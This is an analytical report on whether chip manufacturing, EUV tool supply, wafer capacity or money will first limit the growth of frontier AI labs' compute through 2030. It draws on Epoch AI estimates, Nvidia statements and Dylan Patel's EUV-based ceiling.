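Such gains have become expensive. Anthropic's lease costs $15 billion a year at the full rate, or about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour if spread over Colossus 1 alone. The true hourly price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. The full rate comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill of about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That bill reportedly doubled in the second quarter, while Anthropic's computing capacity may have grown much less.

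The seller was also one of the five leading labs, so the lease moved chips from a weaker frontier developer to a stronger one and left the five labs' combined share unchanged. It shows that one lab can grow by outbidding others even in a sold-out market, but it is weaker evidence that labs can easily get the chips that advertisers, cloud customers and smaller developers use.

### When the room runs out

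Epoch AI illustrates the limit with a simple case. Two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share after *t* years is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

A 20% share doubles to 40% in about 2.5 years and passes 80% within five. Starting at 20% is realistic, since Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15–20% at the end of 2025. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and outside forecasts of both labs' power capacity suggested another fourfold rise in 2026.

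The result depends heavily on how fast factories add chips. If the world's stock only doubled each year while the two labs still quadrupled theirs, their share would double in one year and reach 100% in about 2.3. A tight factory limit would use up the headroom much sooner, so the two sides of the dispute are less independent than they look. The headroom also shrinks faster if more labs keep pace. Five labs that started with 38% of the stock and quadrupled their chips each year, while the world's stock tripled, would hold every AI chip after about 3.3 years, in the spring of 2029. They would meet resistance long before then, because other users would pay more to keep their remaining chips.

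After that point, the labs' compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that for the labs to keep quadrupling their compute, total AI capex would have to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring capex to $8 trillion in 2030, at least twice the more generous reading of Huang's forecast. Even Nvidia's optimistic forecast therefore implies that growth in the labs' compute will slow by the end of the decade, though it need not stop.

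### Whether money runs out first

The labs and their suppliers might also run short of money before they run short of chips. Epoch AI observed in May that capex already consumed most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. If capex rises by another 60% in 2027 and profits rise more slowly, hyperscalers will have to borrow much more or slow their spending. But they have customers waiting, and Kress put the cloud industry's backlog of signed business at more than $2 trillion.

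The labs are more exposed. Kress said in August that they were growing faster than "their balance sheets and credit profiles can support". To help, Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs and will back the credit of one of them for nearly 2 GW of compute. It has also recruited six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, with a target of raising over $500 billion from other investors. Kress acknowledged that some people would call the arrangements circular financing, since Nvidia helps pay for purchases of its own chips, but said that the labs' demand is real and that Nvidia could redeploy the chips to other customers if a lab failed.

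Her figures give a rough idea of how much this support matters. If Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2027 are set at 100, customers' forecasts in August implied demand of about 200 the following year, and Nvidia expected to supply about 170. But Kress also expected roughly a quarter of that year's business, about 43, to come from labs for which Nvidia would use its own balance sheet. If those labs lost that support and found no other, demand would fall to about 157, below the 170 Nvidia expected to supply. Other lenders might well step in, and Huang said unconstrained growth would be "a lot higher" than 70%. Still, the shortage of chips in 2027 depends partly on Nvidia's willingness to finance its customers, and without that financing, money could become a tighter limit than chip supply.

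## How many AI chips can be built by 2030

Whether money or chips run short first depends on how many chips factories can make. In August 2024, Epoch AI projected the largest training run that chip production would allow by 2030. In March 2026, Patel calculated a ceiling on chip production from the number of EUV tools, the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced wafers. Both estimates allow for far more chips than exist today, but they make different assumptions about what is scarce.

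### Epoch AI's 2024 projection

The computing used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI projected that at this rate, a leading training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. Such a run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. (At 40% of their rated speed, 20 million would take about five months.) Epoch AI assumed that one lab could get at most about 20% of the world's chips, so there would have to be about 100 million worldwide.

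Epoch AI separately estimated how many AI chips the factories could supply. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year. After allowing for rising prices, Epoch AI took this to mean about 35% more chips a year. A forecast by AMD implied about 60%, and packaging capacity had recently grown by 30–100% a year. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the number of AI dies would grow by 30–100% a year. It also assumed that a leading lab would hold 10–40% of the world's AI chips and train on about 80% of them for two to nine months. In the median case, a single training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 20 million to 400 million) and reach 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

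The two figures of 100 million chips are easy to confuse. The first is how many chips the world would need in total for one lab to do a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second is how many chips would be used in a single run more than four times that size. If a lab had 20% of the world's chips and used 80% of them for the larger run, the world would need about 625 million.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that electric power would become a limit before chips did. It saw little risk of a shortage of logic wafers, because the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity. It modelled data-centre chips as using about 20% of leading-edge wafers through 2030. AI chips have since taken a much larger share of the newest leading-edge wafers, which raises AI chip output now but leaves fewer wafers to divert from other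 products later.

### How output has grown since

Epoch AI finds that the computing power that chip designers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

A 2.5-fold yearly increase in computing power is growth of 150%, well above the 30–100% projected in 2024. But that projection was for the number of dies, and computing power also rises when each die gets faster. As a rough comparison, Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that Nvidia sold 2.4 times as much computing power per month in the first nine months of 2025 as in 2024, but only about 14% more chips. Most of the new chips were Blackwells, which have two dies each, so the number of dies rose by about 76%, within the projected range.

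The pace seems to have continued in 2026, at least for Google's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, about 2.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for the same quarter of 2025.

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, they would add 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, for a total of about 137 million. The world would then pass the first of Epoch AI's two 100 million figures about three years early. The table applies slower growth rates to the same starting point and ignores chips that wear out.

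| Yearly growth in computing power added, after 2025 | H100-equivalents, end of 2027 | H100-equivalents, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 million | 87 million |
| 30% | 60 million | 177 million |
| 100% | 100 million | 847 million |
| 150% (the trend since 2024) | 137 million | 2.2 billion |

The number of chips built by 2030 depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates for individual chips a margin of about 1.5-fold in either direction. If the true stock were a third smaller than estimated, growth at the current trend would make up the difference in about five months.

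A stock of 100 million chips would not guarantee the run, however, because Epoch AI's calculation assumes that one lab has 20% of the world's chips and uses all of them for it. OpenAI had about 11% at the end of 2025. If it kept that share and used half of its chips for the run, the world stock would need to be about 360 million. The stock would reach that level in early 2029 on the current trend, or later that year if additions doubled annually. At 30% growth, it would not reach that level by 2030.

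Press forecasts sometimes confuse the number of AI chips with their computing power. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a July 2026 *New York Times* article that forecast the number of AI chips would double every nine months, from 20 million to about 200 million by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* counts roughly 20 million physical chips by late 2025, which happens to match the figure in H100-equivalents. But the nine-month doubling time applies to the computing power added each quarter. The number of chips has grown more slowly, so 200 million is probably too high.

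### Why growth may slow

Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Wafer supply is a better reason to doubt that growth will continue, because by 2027 AI chip designers may have few N3 wafers left to take from phones and PCs.

After that, growth has to come from new wafers and better chips. Epoch AI found that TSMC's wafer capacity grew only about 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its capex grew 15%. It estimated that if capex grew 50% a year, capacity could grow 27%. Even then, computing power per wafer would have to almost double every year to sustain 2.5-fold growth. Chip performance has risen only about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Part of that came from bigger chips, which use more of each wafer, and part came from less precise arithmetic, where Epoch AI thinks most of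 the easy gains are gone.

Epoch AI has also argued that larger projects take longer. A lab can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data centre for hundreds of thousands usually takes one to two years. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, because ASML needs 12–18 months to deliver its equipment and the factory then has to install it and raise yields. A new advanced factory takes four to five years, including permits. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year to a project.

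Longer projects also delay the next investment, because investors want to see what one expansion earns before paying for another ten times as large. When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute, and its spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have had $1 trillion worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the delays to push that back to about 2035.

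So far, the labs have sped up instead. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Investors also seem less willing to wait. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that some of ASML's customers want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

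Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be only half as large, and that labs could keep enlarging their training runs for a year or two by using a bigger share of their chips for them. The argument still matters for factories. If a new factory takes four to five years, one meant to produce chips in 2030 must already be under way. If it takes the 15 to 20 months TSMC expects for its second N3 factory in Tainan, work could start as late as 2028.

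### The ceiling set by EUV tools

Only ASML makes EUV tools, and it is slow to make more. Patel starts his calculation with the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Rubin chips: about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 5 nm wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. An N3 wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers. The rest of the calculation is short:

- The N3 wafers need 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
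- A tool that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes a year.
- A gigawatt a year therefore takes about 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds to 3.5.
- Chipmakers have 250–300 tools. ASML makes about 70 a year, and Patel expects 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by the end of the decade, for a total of about 700 in 2030.
- 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW of new AI capacity a year.

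The result is an upper limit because it counts every EUV tool as making AI chips. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers also need EUV, and if they used half of the tools, the other half would support 100 GW of AI chips. The total also includes tools shipped during 2030, which would produce little that year because ASML takes each machine apart for shipping and needs many months to reassemble and test it. The remaining 600 or so tools would support roughly 170 GW if they all made AI chips.

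Other simplifications make the ceiling too low. Patel deliberately ignores improvements in the tools, although he says their capabilities have more than doubled since the early models and ASML is raising the light source's power from 500 to 1,000 watts. If tools delivered from 2026 on were 50% faster than he assumes, the ceiling would rise from 200 to about 260 GW.

ASML may also build more EUV tools. In October 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the supply planned for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. According to Xinhua, the company was looking for ways to exceed the 30% capacity increase it had planned for 2028, and had begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven. Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* reports that, according to JPMorgan analysts who met ASML's finance chief, the company was studying how to make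 more than 110 EUV tools in 2028. Patel did not expect output that high before the end of the decade. But making 110 tools a year from 2028 to 2030 would raise his ceiling only to about 215 GW, because most of the tools in use in 2030 will be older ones.

Patel says ASML can't simply double its output because its machines are so hard to build. Each one needs about 18 nearly flawless mirrors from the German company Zeiss, where he guesses that fewer than a thousand specialists make them. A light source from San Diego hits droplets of tin with three precisely timed laser pulses, and two stages accelerate the wafer and the pattern in opposite directions at about nine times gravity. More than ten thousand suppliers contribute parts.

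Skilled labour could limit the whole chip industry in the same way. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, 2025) concludes that shortages of skilled people make it unlikely that chip factories could supply more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative computing by 2034. An H100 running at full rated speed for a year performs about 6 × 10²² FLOP, so 10³⁶ FLOP would take 16 trillion H100s a year and would be enough for five million training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Even if chip output kept growing 2.5-fold a year until 2034, the world's chips would perform only about a hundredth of 10³⁶ FLOP. The limit is far too high to affect training runs before 2030, and the paper also considers a significant expansion of chipmaking plausible.

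Chipmakers could also use older factories, which can make 7 nm chips without EUV. Patel's interviewer pointed out that Nvidia's chips became only about three times faster at 16-bit arithmetic between the 7 nm A100 and the newer B100. Patel replied that this understates the gap, because a large model runs on many chips at once and loses time whenever data moves between them. In his example, Blackwell outperforms the previous generation, Hopper, by about 20 times when running large models at a set speed. But he noted that both use the same generation of manufacturing process, so the gain comes from better design, and designers could apply some of those improvements to 7 nm chips. He thinks the older factories might return to use if computing became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and power.

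### Wafers, money and EUV

Chipmakers also need factories to house the EUV tools. Patel estimates that each gigawatt of AI chips takes 55,000 N3 wafers, so building 200 GW in a year would take about 920,000 wafers a month. He says no company makes a million wafers a month on a single process, and his interviewer used a round figure of 150,000 a month for N3. Memory makers would also have to supply 2.8 million DRAM wafers a month.

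Epoch AI's older estimates put TSMC's combined capacity for 5 nm and 3 nm at 2.2 million wafers a year in early 2024, with leading-edge production expected to grow 5–20% a year. By 2030 that would be roughly 3–6.6 million wafers a year, enough for about 50–110 GW if all of them were used for AI chips. At the faster growth rate of 27%, there would be enough for about 150 GW. These figures assume that later chips will need as many wafers per gigawatt as Rubin, but they suggest that factory space will run out before EUV tools do.

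It is also hard to imagine anyone paying for 200 GW a year. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion, so 200 GW would cost $10 trillion. Making the chips for a gigawatt takes 3.5 EUV tools, which cost chipmakers only about $1.2 billion and last for years. On the larger reading of Huang's forecast, spending reaches $3–4 trillion a year by 2030, which would buy 60–80 GW and require only 210–280 EUV tools. If a gigawatt cost $70 billion by then, the same money would buy only 43–57 GW.

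The next table converts the growth trend to the same units. It starts from 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the figure for Nvidia's GB200 servers, and raises that by 40% a year, Epoch AI's estimate of how fast leading chips have become more energy-efficient. The cost stays at $50 billion per gigawatt.

| Year | H100-equivalents added at 2.5-fold growth | New capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
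| 2026 | 33 million | 20 GW | $1.0 trillion |
| 2027 | 83 million | 35 GW | $1.8 trillion |
| 2028 | 208 million | 63 GW | $3.2 trillion |
| 2029 | 521 million | 113 GW | $5.6 trillion |
| 2030 | 1.3 billion | 202 GW | $10 trillion |

The first row fits Epoch AI's expectation that world AI capex would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. The later rows suggest that a shortage of logic wafers would probably slow the trend before a shortage of money did. In 2027, 35 GW of Rubin-like chips would need about 1.9 million N3 wafers. If factories made 150,000 a month and AI took the 86% share that SemiAnalysis projects, AI would get about 1.5 million wafers that year, enough for 28 GW. Chips made on 5 nm could fill part of the gap.

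If the new factories open on time, money becomes the tighter limit in 2028. Continuing the trend would then cost more than $3 trillion a year, a level Nvidia expects only by the end of the decade. If Huang meant $3–4 trillion in total over five years, the money would run out during 2028. The supply of EUV tools would not stop the trend until around 2030, when it would reach Patel's upper limit.

Growth would continue below those limits, but more slowly. Spending at Huang's larger figure would buy 60–80 GW in 2030. At the efficiency assumed in the table, that would provide about 390–520 million H100-equivalents in that year alone, roughly 20 to 25 times as many as chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.
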